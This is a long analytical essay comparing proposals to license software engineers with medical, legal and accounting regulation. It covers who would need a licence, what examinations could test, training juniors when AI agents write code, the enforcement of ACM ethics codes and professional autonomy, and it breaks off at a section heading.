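Medical work is fairly easy to define because a doctor treats a particular patient. California reserves almost all diagnosis and treatment for licensed doctors and lets them delegate routine tasks to assistants. Britain reserves a list of acts, such as prescribing. Under either system, a hospital can tell which of its staff need a licence.

It is harder to tell who would need a licence on a large software project. Knight and Leveson listed the people who might work on one: those who write the requirements, design the system, write the code, look after the stored versions, test the result and manage the project. Other people wrote the off-the-shelf components that the system runs on. Knight and Leveson asked which of them would need a licence, and whether someone who uses a spreadsheet, designs a website or sets up SAP (a business system that companies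 adapt to their own needs) is practising software engineering.

A spreadsheet full of formulas is a program, so a law that covered all programming would apply to millions of office workers. But exempting spreadsheets would leave out some dangerous programs, such as one a hospital pharmacist might use to calculate doses.

Supporters of licensing would handle teams as civil engineering does, by having a licensed engineer sign off on the work. Don Bagert and Phillip Laplante, both licensed engineers, contributed to NCEES's *Software Engineering Practice Standards Licensure Guide* (2012), a draft for state licensing boards. Under the guide, a licensed engineer supervises the team, checks its work and makes the final design decisions, while the other members need no licence. Hospitals divide work in much the same way. One engineer may struggle to check a million lines of code, as does anyone else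 who has to approve a large system.

For the spreadsheet question, the guide's contributors look at how much harm the software could do if it failed. They give the example of two programs with identical functions, one in an airliner's flight controls and the other in a flight simulator game. Only the airliner's program needs a licensed engineer. They suggest that a board ask whether the software:

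- controls a device that could directly injure someone if it malfunctioned
- puts a person's or company's assets at more risk than everyday business does
- exposes identifying information in a way that breaks the law
- interacts with other systems in a way that directly does any of these things

Laplante (2011), in *Safe and Secure Software Systems and the Role Professional Licensure*, applied these tests to examples. Software in an insulin pump, a car's brakes or a roller coaster meets the first test, and pension management software probably meets the second. Laplante also paired critical systems with less critical ones: a vending machine for hot pizza with one for soda, robot surgery with an automated tattoo machine, and a pension system with online stock trading. Laplante labelled the less critical systems "Non critical (?)". The question mark was justified, because a tattoo machine drives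 needles into people's skin and so seems to meet the first test too.

The test about interactions causes the most trouble. A program that is harmless by itself may bring down a critical system through a chain of connections. Laplante wondered whether such a program should then count as critical, and thought judges and juries might have to decide. A court ruling would come too late for an engineer who needs to know beforehand whether a job requires a licence. The NCEES guide acknowledges that almost all software could add to these risks in some way, and it leaves each state board to set its own threshold.

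A legislature could avoid much of this uncertainty by listing types of software, as English law lists six reserved legal activities. The English list is odd in places, but people can look up what is on it. A list of software would need regular updates and would still miss some dangerous programs.

Supporters mostly expect a licensing requirement to leave out the great majority of programmers. Steve McConnell, who wrote a 1999 book on making software a profession, estimated that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of programmers would eventually hold a licence, according to MCPmag's *Is Certification the Answer?* (2001). Isaak, in *Get Software Right*, guesses that 90 per cent of software does not affect health or safety or expose companies to much liability. Neither estimate comes with data. But if supporters want roughly this, the questions about spreadsheets and websites are mainly objections to a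 much broader licence than the one they propose.

Two of the objections about who needs a licence apply only to American law. Engineers who need a licence must hold one in every state where they practise. Knight and Leveson thought this impractical for a team spread over several states or a product on sale in all of them, especially as most states charged between $80 and $200 a year. The industrial exemption would also excuse almost everyone who writes safety-critical software, so mainly consultants and teachers would need a licence. Texas's version, which the NCEES guide reprints, names computer software among the products it covers. A national licence without the exemption would avoid both problems, though it would be a much bigger change than adding software to the list of engineering branches.

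### What a licence holder would have to know

American medical schools teach broadly the same sciences and clinical subjects, whatever specialty a student later chooses. Doctors agree on what a new doctor should have studied, even though they disagree about many treatments.

Knight and Leveson thought that software engineers had no such agreement, at least about safety-critical systems. Different systems needed different techniques, and researchers had done little to find out which ones worked. An IEEE committee was trying to write down the field's essential knowledge, but it had deliberately left out the skills specific to safety-critical systems. These include building real-time software, which must respond within a fixed time, as a car's brakes do. A licence based on the committee's work would therefore have omitted much of what matters most for public safety.

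The committee's work became the *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge*, or SWEBOK. The IEEE Computer Society's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* dates the start of the project to 1998 and the first edition to 2004. Further editions followed in 2014 and 2024, with minor revisions in September 2025. A fifth version is in preparation. Each chapter summarises a subject and lists further reading rather than trying to cover it in full. Invited experts comment on a draft chapter first, then a larger group of practitioners answers about 14 questions on its relevance and usefulness, and finally anyone may comment.

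The current edition of the IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024) has 18 chapters. Most cover building and running a system, from requirements and design to testing and maintenance. Others cover management, quality, economics, professional practice, and the underlying computing, mathematics and engineering. The chapters on architecture, operations and security are new, but there is still no chapter on safety-critical or real-time systems. The contents pages list a section on safety, security and assurance in the design chapter, and one on integrity levels, which grade software by the risk if it fails, in the quality chapter. Each section takes up only part of a page. The gap that Knight and Leveson complained about has narrowed, but anyone writing an examination for engineers who build pacemakers would need to find much of the material elsewhere.

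SWEBOK covers only "generally accepted" knowledge, which its industrial advisers defined as whatever belongs in the study material for a software engineering licensing examination that a graduate would pass after four years of work. The first edition came out nine years before the United States had such an examination, so the editors had to imagine one. Meanwhile, people who wanted an examination pointed to SWEBOK as evidence that the field had a body of knowledge to test.

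The designers of the national examination also drew on a survey by Laplante and colleagues, in which respondents rated 44 of 48 areas of knowledge as important enough to test. Respondents largely agreed regardless of sex, experience or region. That is more agreement than ACM's position would suggest. But most people who received the survey never completed it, and those who did may have been keener on licensing than those who didn't. Agreeing that design matters is also easier than agreeing on what good design is. When asked how much of the examination should cover design, respondents gave answers ranging from 1 to 50 per cent.

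The computer scientist David Parnas supports licensing but thinks that attempts to write a body of knowledge for software are "doomed to fail". Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, argues that developers know a huge number of facts and disagree about which ones matter. Many of these facts become irrelevant within a few years, and many concern arbitrary features of particular tools. He would instead base the licence on a list of capabilities, or things an engineer can do. Universities could then choose which facts and methods to teach, as long as their graduates had those capabilities.

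This approach would also require people to agree on a list of capabilities. Parnas admits that they have not, and says this failure has made it impossible for licensing and accreditation bodies to do their jobs. *Professional Licensing and the Social Transformation of Software Engineers* (2005), which compares the history of medicine with that of software, predicted that licensing would come, but only after a wait, possibly a long one, for the professional societies to agree on criteria. More than twenty years later, the societies still have not agreed.

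Parnas's approach does help answer the objection that software changes too fast. Knight and Leveson noted that a licensing examination typically took three years to update. Most states' licences also lasted for life, so an engineer who graduated in 1970 and had learned nothing since could still hold one. Parnas (2011), in *Software Engineering—Missing in Action*, replies that engineers learn basic mathematics and science so that they can understand new technology and judge when it calls for new procedures. An examination on those lasting principles would not need constant revision.

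Medicine also changes fast, so states require licensed doctors to continue their education, and British doctors must regularly show that they are up to date. Laplante expected licensed software engineers to renew every year, perhaps with compulsory training. The complaint about the 1970 graduate is therefore about how American states renewed engineering licences, which a state could fix without giving up licensing. Three years is also not especially slow for the basics of the field, since SWEBOK has gone ten years between editions.

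Knight and Leveson also objected that the PE licence is so general that a PE might approve safety-critical software while knowing little about that type of system. But medical licences are just as general. A Californian doctor who has never trained as a cardiologist may lawfully practise cardiology. To prevent most of the harm this could cause, patients rely on specialty boards and on hospitals that check a doctor's training before hiring.

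The NCEES guide describes something similar for software. An engineer might specialise in a type of product, such as medical devices, in an activity, such as testing, or in a quality, such as security, in addition to having the knowledge that all software engineers share. Software already has plenty of specialist certificates, but IEEE-USA InSight notes that most cover one company's products, such as Microsoft's or Cisco's. The objection to a general licence is a good reason to add specialist checks, but not to reject general licences altogether, because the same argument would rule out the medical one.

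### What an examination can measure

American medicine assesses new doctors through both a licensing examination and supervised work with patients. The examination, which is mostly multiple choice, mainly has to show that a candidate knows enough medicine, because senior doctors can observe how well the candidate treats patients.

The PE route also combines examinations with experience, but it starts with the fundamentals examination, which suits computer science graduates badly. A branch of engineering needed at least 100 departments with accredited degrees to have its own section of that examination, and Knight and Leveson did not know of a single accredited software engineering degree in the United States. Some computer science departments were outside engineering schools, and many competent software engineers had no computing degree. In 2012, the NCEES guide predicted that a new version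 of the examination, called "Electrical, Computer, and Software", would suit software engineers better, but the current version is called only "electrical and computer". These problems are an argument against making programmers qualify as traditional engineers, but a new licence could have an examination on computing from the start.

The exam's format is a harder problem. NCEES once set questions that examiners marked by judgement, but it switched to multiple choice because candidates who did not get full marks brought legal challenges. Each question must now have one correct answer and several demonstrably wrong ones. Knight and Leveson doubted that such questions could test whether someone can build a safety-critical system.

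Thornton (2012), in *Professional Licensure for Software Engineers*, replies that a university examination has to separate the best students from the merely good, but a licensing examination only has to show whether a candidate meets a minimum standard. Simple questions about single concepts are enough for that. Thornton compares it to the examination for a driving licence, which gives everyone who passes the same right to drive. But learner drivers also have to drive with an examiner in the car, and the PE examination has no equivalent. The PE route relies on experience and references to show what a candidate can do, and neither is as consistent as a driving test.

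Knight and Leveson also doubted that a minimum standard would be worth having. Employers could not find enough programmers at the time, so Knight and Leveson thought nobody would accept an examination that excluded many programmers. They thought an easier examination would be acceptable but would do little to improve safety-critical software. Employers had ignored earlier computing examinations with a low pass mark.

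Supporters reply that no licence guarantees good work. Laplante acknowledges that licensed doctors kill patients through malpractice and that licensed software engineers would also make dangerous mistakes. *Licensing Software Engineers*, a 1999 column in ACM's magazine, points out that employers value college degrees even though a degree guarantees nothing either. Medical licensing does not stop every incompetent doctor, but it "certainly improves the odds". The column also predicts that licensing would improve the field by forcing it to define and organise its knowledge.

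There is very little evidence on whether a software licence would improve the odds. Law and Kim linked stricter medical licensing to lower death rates from some conditions, but too few people took the software examination for a similar study. According to an opinion piece in IEEE-USA InSight, the burden of proof is on supporters of a licence, since doctors and lawyers persuaded governments that their professions reduced risk to the public and no group of software developers has yet done so.

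The dispute about the pass mark depends partly on how bad existing programmers are. Parnas calls the quality of most software "simply terrible" and says many graduates lack the necessary capabilities. If so, even a basic examination of those capabilities might fail many working programmers. That would make the licence more useful but much harder to introduce. It would be easier to introduce if it covered only a few critical jobs, or if there were a surplus of programmers. The shortage that worried Knight and Leveson may no longer exist. Technology companies had laid off almost 200,000 people in 2026 by the end of October, according to *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* (Bellack, 2026).

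### What to test when AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the code that programmers used to write by hand. Jonathan Bellack, who writes the newsletter Platformocracy, thinks that software engineers will come to resemble architects. A junior programmer traditionally starts with small, low-risk jobs such as fixing bugs, and works up to designing whole systems. Junior architects don't have to do any construction work. They start at the edges of a project, with analysis and visualisation, and gradually take on the detailed drawings while a licensed architect reviews their work. To get a licence they need a degree, a pass in a six-part examination and, often, several years of experience. This usually takes more than a decade from the start of college.

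In 1999, McConnell compared software engineers to architects and programmers to carpenters. In Bellack's version, AI agents are the carpenters, and the engineer has to write specifications that won't mislead them and then check what they produce. Alenezi (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* and came to a similar view. He lists four abilities that engineers will need: stating precisely what a system should do, verifying the result, coordinating several agents, and taking responsibility for the outcome. Verification matters because AI-written code often looks correct and runs, but does the wrong thing or has a subtle security flaw.

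The old PE examination already concentrated on the work that Bellack and Alenezi expect humans to keep, so it would need less rewriting than it might seem. Laplante and colleagues assigned only 9 of its 80 questions to construction, which covers writing code, and a total of 47 to requirements, design, testing, and safety, security and privacy. However, the examination contained nothing on managing AI agents.

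Advice about managing agents may not belong in an examination. Bellack wants senior engineers to write down what they are learning about AI agents as a body of knowledge for the next generation. Much of it is likely to be the short-lived knowledge that Parnas warns about, because tips for one year's models may be useless with the next year's. The ability to write a clear specification or find the flaw in a program should stay useful for longer.

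These abilities are difficult to test with multiple-choice questions. Alenezi reports a proposal that universities should ask students to defend their work aloud and show how they reasoned about the AI's output. NCEES would probably face legal challenges again if it marked candidates that way, but British engineers have had to pass a technical interview to become chartered, so the difficulty seems to be American. Examiners could also plant known faults in a program and count how many each candidate finds, which would give an objective mark. If they allowed AI in the examination room, the mark would partly measure the AI, but if they banned it, they would be testing candidates under conditions that never occur at work.

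The comparison with architects has a weakness. An architect can see that a wall is in the wrong place without knowing how to build one, but finding a fault in a program may require much more detailed knowledge of how programs work, which people have so far gained mostly by writing them. Bellack accepts that software is safe today only because senior engineers have spent years working closely on code, but hopes a new kind of training can replace that experience.

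There is little direct evidence on this. Alenezi describes an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers, in which AI assistance cut the median time for a task by 30.7 per cent. Different developers then extended that code without AI. They took about as long as developers who extended code written without AI, and the quality of their work was similar. This is reassuring about people who already know how to program, but it leaves open how well someone who never learned to program by hand could supervise AI agents.

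### How juniors would qualify

Most professional licences require both an examination and work experience, which people can gain only if someone hires them. Bellack worries that companies will stop hiring beginners if a senior engineer can do the work of a team. One head of engineering told Bellack that AI would let him cut his team of ten to three or four, but he was looking for other useful work for them instead. In October 2026, Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, 27 per cent of its staff.

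These numbers are weaker evidence about beginners than they look, because they cover layoffs and buyouts among staff of every age and job, and a company may lay off experienced people while still hiring graduates. Bellack also attributes the layoffs partly to the cost of building data centres and other infrastructure for AI. AI could plausibly be closing off the usual way into the profession, but showing this would require figures on how many beginners companies hire.

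In *How Will We Train Developers If AI Does the Routine Work*, Stiefel interviews the developer Scott Hanselman, who suggests that software companies should train juniors the way hospitals train nurses. In what nurses call preceptorship, a new nurse works alongside an experienced one, whose job is to teach the newcomer and judge when they are ready to work alone. Junior developers would not need a supply of easy tasks to learn from, because they could learn on difficult work with somebody competent watching.

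Someone has to pay for the preceptor's time. According to Bellack, junior architects cost their firms more than they bring in for the first few years. Architecture firms have good reason to accept this because they will always need licensed architects to stamp their plans. Software companies have no such need and may prefer to hire engineers that another company has trained. A compulsory licence could change that for companies that build critical systems, because they would always need licensed engineers.

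The licence could come before or after the supervised work. Nurses usually pass their examination and then work with a preceptor, whereas American doctors usually need some residency before they get a full licence. A software licence at graduation would be easier to obtain, but it could test only what a university can teach. A licence after several years of supervised work would reveal more about a candidate, but companies would have to offer enough places. Britain compromises by giving new doctors provisional registration, which lets them treat patients only under supervision. A similar arrangement might suit junior engineers who use AI agents, because, as Bellack points out, a beginner with a team of agents can do far more damage than one fixing a few bugs by hand.

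## The duty to put ethical standards first

A skilled engineer can still build something harmful because an employer wants it. Doctors, lawyers and accountants also face pressure from whoever pays them, so each profession has a code of ethics that ranks some duties above the payer's wishes. Software engineers have similar codes that put the public first, which sounds stricter than a doctor's duty to a patient, but almost nobody enforces them.

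### Whose interests come first

The American Medical Association's code requires a doctor caring for a patient to "regard responsibility to the patient as paramount". British doctors must make the care of patients their first concern. The duty has limits, and a doctor may have to break a patient's confidence to protect other people, for instance if a patient with uncontrolled epilepsy keeps driving. But a doctor choosing a treatment knows to put the patient's interests first.

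Lawyers have duties to their clients and to the legal system, and these can conflict. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, describe a lawyer as a representative of clients and also "an officer of the legal system". A lawyer may argue for a client whom the public would rather see lose, but may not lie to the judge or knowingly offer false evidence. English solicitors must act in each client's best interests, but the proper administration of justice takes priority if the two conflict.

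Auditors are in an unusual position because the company they examine also pays them. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an auditor "owes ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. Under the international code on which ICAEW bases its own, all accountants similarly accept a "responsibility to act in the public interest".

The two main software codes resemble the auditor's code. In its current code, ACM (2018) states that "the public good is always the primary consideration". In the late 1990s, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote a code specifically for software engineers. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson report in *Computer Society and ACM Approve Software Engineering Code of Ethics* that an early draft of this code began with duties concerning the product. The drafters later put duties to the public first, to match the order in which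 engineers should consider their obligations.

The final version, the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, has eight principles. The first is to act consistently with the public interest. The second is to serve the client and employer, but only in ways consistent with the public interest. Under the more detailed clauses, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and properly tested, and that it will not make people's lives worse, erode their privacy or damage the environment. Taken literally, that would stop an engineer from approving many apps that make money by collecting personal data. Under the code, managers should not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns, though an engineer who refuses an order on ethical grounds may still lose their job.

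### Who the public is

Most programmers have no equivalent of a patient. Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, give the example of an engineer who writes software for a kitchen appliance. The engineer may work for a supplier that sells the software to a manufacturer, which sells the appliance to a family the engineer will never meet. Of the 181 respondents to a survey in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), about three-quarters always or mostly understood how their code fitted into the product, but only about a third always knew how it affected the people who used it.

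The codes define the public broadly. The ACM code states that "all people are stakeholders in computing", which includes users, people who never use the product, and presumably the company's own staff and shareholders. Under the code, engineers should give more weight to less advantaged people when groups' interests conflict.

This is enough to settle some cases. In ACM's *Case Study* on misleading web design, a developer called Stewart has to replace a shopping site's buttons with arrows. The left arrow looks like a back button but accepts the basic product. The right arrow selects a more expensive product and adds a warranty without asking. Stewart warns his manager that the design will probably trick people into buying things they don't want. The design deceives the site's customers, so it breaches the duty of honesty in both codes. It also mixes red and green text, which some colour-blind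 customers will struggle to read, and ACM treats a failure to design for accessibility as possible discrimination.

The duty is harder to apply when nobody is deceived. Suppose a video app starts the next video automatically. Most users like this and the company sells more advertising, but some teenagers stay up too late watching. Under ACM's code, engineers should minimise harm and give priority to vulnerable groups, but the code has no rule for how much harm to a few people outweighs a small convenience for millions. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), the code urges companies not to market some products at all if they cannot reduce the ill effects. Two conscientious engineers could disagree about whether that applies to this feature.

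Doctors also weigh benefits against harms, but usually for a single patient, who can refuse the treatment. An engineer has to weigh one person's interests against another's, often without asking either. Loui and Miller discuss a partial remedy called "software informed consent", in which developers would explain to customers, in language they can understand, the known faults in a program and the chance of undiscovered ones. This would help someone choosing a car with automatic braking, but not a pedestrian who steps in front of that car.

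*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that whether to build a particular tool is a question of business ethics for the company, while developers are responsible for choices within their control. On this view, the video app's managers would be responsible for deciding to have automatic play, and its developer for making it easy to turn off. This division is sensible, but it gives up much of what the codes promise, because managers often make the choices that matter most to the public.

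The auditor's duty to strangers is workable because the law defines it narrowly. Auditors must use detailed standards to judge whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, but they do not have to decide whether its products are good for society. An engineer who had to confirm that a car's brakes met a published safety standard would have a similarly manageable duty, and other engineers could check whether the engineer had fulfilled it. A general duty to serve the public good is much harder to enforce.

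### A complaint against a doctor

In Britain, a serious complaint about a doctor goes through these stages:

1. Anyone can report a doctor to the GMC, including patients, colleagues, employers and the police. The GMC closes most reports without a full investigation.
2. In the remaining cases, investigators collect medical records, witness statements and often an expert's opinion, and the doctor can respond. If patients may be in danger in the meantime, a tribunal can suspend the doctor or restrict the doctor's work immediately.
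3. Two case examiners, one a doctor and one not, decide what happens next. They can close the case, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor, or send the case to a tribunal.
4. The tribunal, which includes both doctors and non-doctors, decides whether the allegations are more likely true than not. It then decides whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired.
5. If so, the tribunal can restrict the doctor's work, suspend the doctor for up to a year, or strike the doctor off the register. A doctor who has been struck off must wait at least five years before applying to return.
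6. The doctor can appeal to a court within 28 days.

American medical boards can also suspend or revoke a licence, and doctors there can appeal to the courts too.

Regulators use these powers less than the rules might suggest. In 2011 Public Citizen, an American consumer group, looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had taken away or restricted their right to work there. State boards had taken no action against the licences of 55 per cent of them. The figures are old, and some of these doctors may not have deserved to lose a licence, but their hospitals had thought the problems serious enough to act on.

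Boards also depend on people reporting bad doctors, but their colleagues often don't. DesRoches and colleagues surveyed American doctors for a 2010 article in the medical journal *JAMA*. About a third of those who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague at work had not reported that colleague to the relevant authority.

Britain's most notorious failure of medical regulation involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. In 1976, before most of the murders, a court convicted him of drug offences that included forging prescriptions. The General Medical Council (GMC) sent him a warning letter and let him go on practising. The public inquiry into the murders concluded in 2004 that the GMC had been too inclined to protect doctors rather than patients. The GMC has since moved its tribunals into a separate service with its own management.

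### A complaint against an ACM member

ACM's written procedures look similar. Under those in place in August 2022, a person could use a form to report a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged breach. The chair of ACM's ethics committee decided whether to pursue the complaint. If so, ACM could offer the member a way to put things right, or staff and committee members could interview witnesses and examine documents. The chair then decided whether the member had broken the code and recommended any penalty. A member who disagreed could have a hearing before ACM's council, or sometimes a panel of three council members. After a full council hearing, three-quarters of the council had to vote for a penalty.

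Appeals originally went to ACM's president. They now go to an Appeals Committee, which asks for new material or other substantive information that could change the original decision. The committee's ruling is final, whereas a doctor can take a regulator to court.

ACM's penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. ACM can also suspend members, stop them from publishing in its journals, or ban them from its conferences. SIGCHI, ACM's group for research on how people use computers, adds that offenders may lose senior membership grades or eligibility for ACM awards, sometimes for life.

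How much an ACM ban hurts a member depends on their job. Academic computer scientists need to publish and attend conferences, so a ban could badly damage their careers, but a programmer at a bank may never do either. Even if ACM expelled the programmer, they could keep doing the same work, and many programmers have never joined ACM.

ACM, which had more than 100,000 members, had received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code since 2018, according to the *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) in Communications of the ACM. Of these, 2 to 5 a year were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM also received about 100 complaints a year about its publications, for matters such as plagiarism, and about 35 of those were worth pursuing. The report mentions one expulsion, for gross scientific misconduct. That investigation also uncovered a group of researchers who had colluded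 to manipulate peer review.

The known disciplinary cases have mostly concerned how computer scientists treat one another and their research, and the report gives no example of ACM punishing someone for software that harmed the public. The 2022 procedures may be one reason. They let ACM decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in the matter, or if the matter was already the subject of legal action or a government investigation, one of which usually follows the worst software failures.

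Secrecy also weakens the penalties. The GMC's register is public, so a patient or employer can look up a doctor's restrictions. Only ACM's officials and other authorised volunteers can search its database of penalties, which they use to stop people from taking part in activities they are barred from. In nearly a year they ran almost 400,000 searches without finding anyone trying to do so. In 2023 a committee proposed telling more people about serious cases, sometimes including the offender's employer. A law firm warned ACM that the proposal carried a significant risk of defamation claims. ACM had already spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in six months, so a society of volunteers may not be able to afford to act like a regulator.

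Medical boards have a poor record in some respects, but their penalties matter to every doctor because a board can end a career, even if it acts in fewer than half the cases where a hospital has acted. ACM has no power to stop anyone from writing software, however serious the violation.

### Whether reading the code changes decisions

An unenforced code might still be useful if it helped engineers make better decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just become lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, and were given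 a short version of it and a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and either chose between two possible actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers based seven scenarios on questions programmers had posted in an online forum, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. They adapted the other four from an earlier study of business students.

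The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any scenario. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly during official emissions tests than on the road. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

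News stories seemed to matter more. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they had recognised any real events. None of them would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 students would. The researchers suggest teaching developers about notorious cases. That may well help, but students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, which could also explain the difference.

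The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, for example, 71 per cent of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of those who didn't. With about 50 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The comparison group had also just read about the company's strong ethical standards, which may have put them in a similar frame of mind to those who saw the code. Participants also only predicted what they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline.

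Other researchers often cite the experiment but do not seem to have repeated it. The closest later evidence is about ethics teaching. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes a study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi of computer science students taking an ethics course at a small American university. The course had introduced them to several ethical theories, but few mentioned any of the theories when explaining their decisions.

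Research on other workplaces suggests why the ACM code might have so little effect. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) cites an analysis of many earlier studies of unethical behaviour at work, which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference, but that codes helped when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. McNamara and colleagues gave people a document with no penalties attached, which is how most programmers would encounter the ACM code. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a code would fail if breaking it could cost an engineer a licence.

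### How far the comparison with medicine holds

At least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI by 2019, and many of these principles resembled the ones doctors use. Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well for AI developers, because medicine has four advantages: common aims and duties to patients, a long professional history, proven ways to apply principles, and real accountability. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) extends much of this argument to software development in general. Law and accounting are a useful check, because if they manage without one of these advantages, software might too.

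Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's best interests. Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have neither a shared aim of this kind nor a fiduciary duty, since their companies answer to shareholders and may profit from products that harm other people. The same is true of most developers of commercial software.

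However, law works without a common aim in most cases. The lawyers on opposite sides of a lawsuit want opposite results, but each has a clear duty to one client and both have a duty to the court. Auditors often want something different from the managers who hire them, and the investors who rely on their work are usually not their clients. A profession therefore doesn't need a common aim, or even a client to put first. It does seem to need a clear account of whom its members must protect and from what, which the software codes do not provide.

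The American Medical Association published its first code of ethics in 1847. Doctors and governments have since revised medical ethics repeatedly, often after scandals. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the outcry led to new principles for research on human beings. The American Medical Association's code now gives detailed opinions on a wide range of medical practices, while the Association for Computing Machinery's code is much shorter and more general.

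Software has had scandals too. Loui and Miller describe the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that killed three patients and seriously injured three others between 1985 and 1987. The software contained serious errors, and the engineers had left out backup safety hardware that earlier models had. ACM has revised its code twice since then, but the code contains no advice as specific as when to include a hardware backup. It does ask engineers working on systems that society depends on to ensure that suitable standards of care are developed where none exist.

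A lack of history is the easiest of the four differences to overcome, since every profession was once new. Sharma accepts that AI engineers do not yet agree on standards but thinks this is a reason to make them a profession, because shared institutions would force the field to mature. Accounting offers some support for this, since New York passed its first CPA law about half a century before American accountants formally adopted general auditing standards. But the law protected only the title of CPA, so mistaken standards could not have put many people out of work.

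Doctors usually rely on hospital policies and on decisions in similar cases rather than working out what to do from a general principle, and they can take difficult questions to an ethics committee. Lawyers and accountants have turned some of their principles into simple rules. Auditors must be independent, for example, so they may not own shares in a company they audit.

Mittelstadt thinks AI developers lack proven methods for putting ethical standards into practice, partly because people disagree about what a word like "fairness" requires. Methods for building values into technology exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Corrêa and colleagues cite interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where developers saw transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. On responsibility, one interviewee said, "Our responsibility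 is to keep the project on schedule."

This difference is smaller for ordinary software than for AI. Web developers can check a page against published accessibility guidelines, which specify, for instance, how much text must contrast with its background. Security teams have established ways to test for common weaknesses. An inspector could use these methods to check compliance with parts of the codes, though they would not help much with the video app.

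Software differs most from medicine in accountability. Patients can sue doctors for malpractice, and medical boards can take away doctors' licences. Mittelstadt points out that the harshest penalty ACM and the IEEE can impose is expulsion, which does not affect a member's ability to work.

Lawyers can also lose the right to practise, but British accounting falls between medicine and software. If ICAEW expels a chartered accountant, they may still prepare people's tax returns, but they lose the chartered title and the right to sign company audits through ICAEW. Those losses matter because clients value the title and the law requires the audits. By contrast, few employers care whether a programmer belongs to ACM, and almost no software needs a member's signature.

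## Professional autonomy and the employed engineer

A hospital may want a surgeon to send patients home a day earlier than the surgeon thinks safe. The surgeon can point to guidelines that other surgeons wrote, and can refuse to discharge a patient who isn't ready. The guidelines reflect the occupation's autonomy, because surgeons decide among themselves what counts as good surgery. In refusing, the surgeon exercises individual autonomy, the freedom to follow one's own professional judgement when an employer or client wants something else.

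Sociologists have mostly studied how occupations gain control of their standards. Magali Sarfatti Larson argued in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) that occupations campaign for this control over many years, turning expert knowledge into a monopoly and a higher social position. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott described occupations competing for "jurisdiction", the recognised right to do a kind of work, as psychiatrists and clergy once competed to deal with people's personal problems. The ethicist Paul Camenisch, cited in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021), gave a more flattering account. He thought society grants a profession autonomy as a privilege, and that the profession must work for society's benefit in return.

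Eliot Freidson, who studied American doctors, argued that their individual freedom came from the profession's power. Because the law left it to doctors to judge medical work, a hospital administrator had no authority to tell a doctor how to treat a patient. In the 1980s, as more doctors took salaried jobs, he added that the profession could stay in control while ordinary doctors lost their freedom, because senior doctors would write the standards and check everyone else's work.

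In practice, software engineers have some of both kinds of autonomy. Many choose their own tools, and volunteer engineers write many of the internet's technical standards. But they have no monopoly to bargain with, and the law rarely stops an employer from overruling them.

### Rules against outside control

Lawyers have the most explicit protection. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which most states follow in some form, covers lawyers whom one person employs or pays to serve another. They may not let that employer or payer direct their professional judgement. The rule also bars lawyers from practising in a for-profit company if a non-lawyer owns any of it, serves as a director or can control a lawyer's judgement. According to the official comment in the Massachusetts version, *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.4*, these limits protect the lawyer's independence. The D.C.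 Bar has the same rule about judgement but lets non-lawyers take part in a firm on certain conditions, so the two protections can be separated.

Rule 5.4 does not stop a manufacturer from employing lawyers to handle its own legal work. These in-house lawyers have one client, their employer. A software engineer's position is closer to theirs than to that of a law firm partner, who can drop a difficult client and keep the others.

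Many American states, including California, restrict companies from practising medicine, though the rules vary and many let hospitals employ doctors.

Auditors need protection mainly from the companies they audit. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires a listed company's auditor to be hired by its independent directors, not by the managers whose accounts the auditor will check. The Act also bars the auditor from keeping the client's books. A company that dismisses its auditor must announce this publicly and disclose any recent disagreement about the accounts. This alerts investors when a company dismisses an auditor who resisted its managers, but no such rule applies when it replaces an engineer who did the same.

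### How investors got around the rules

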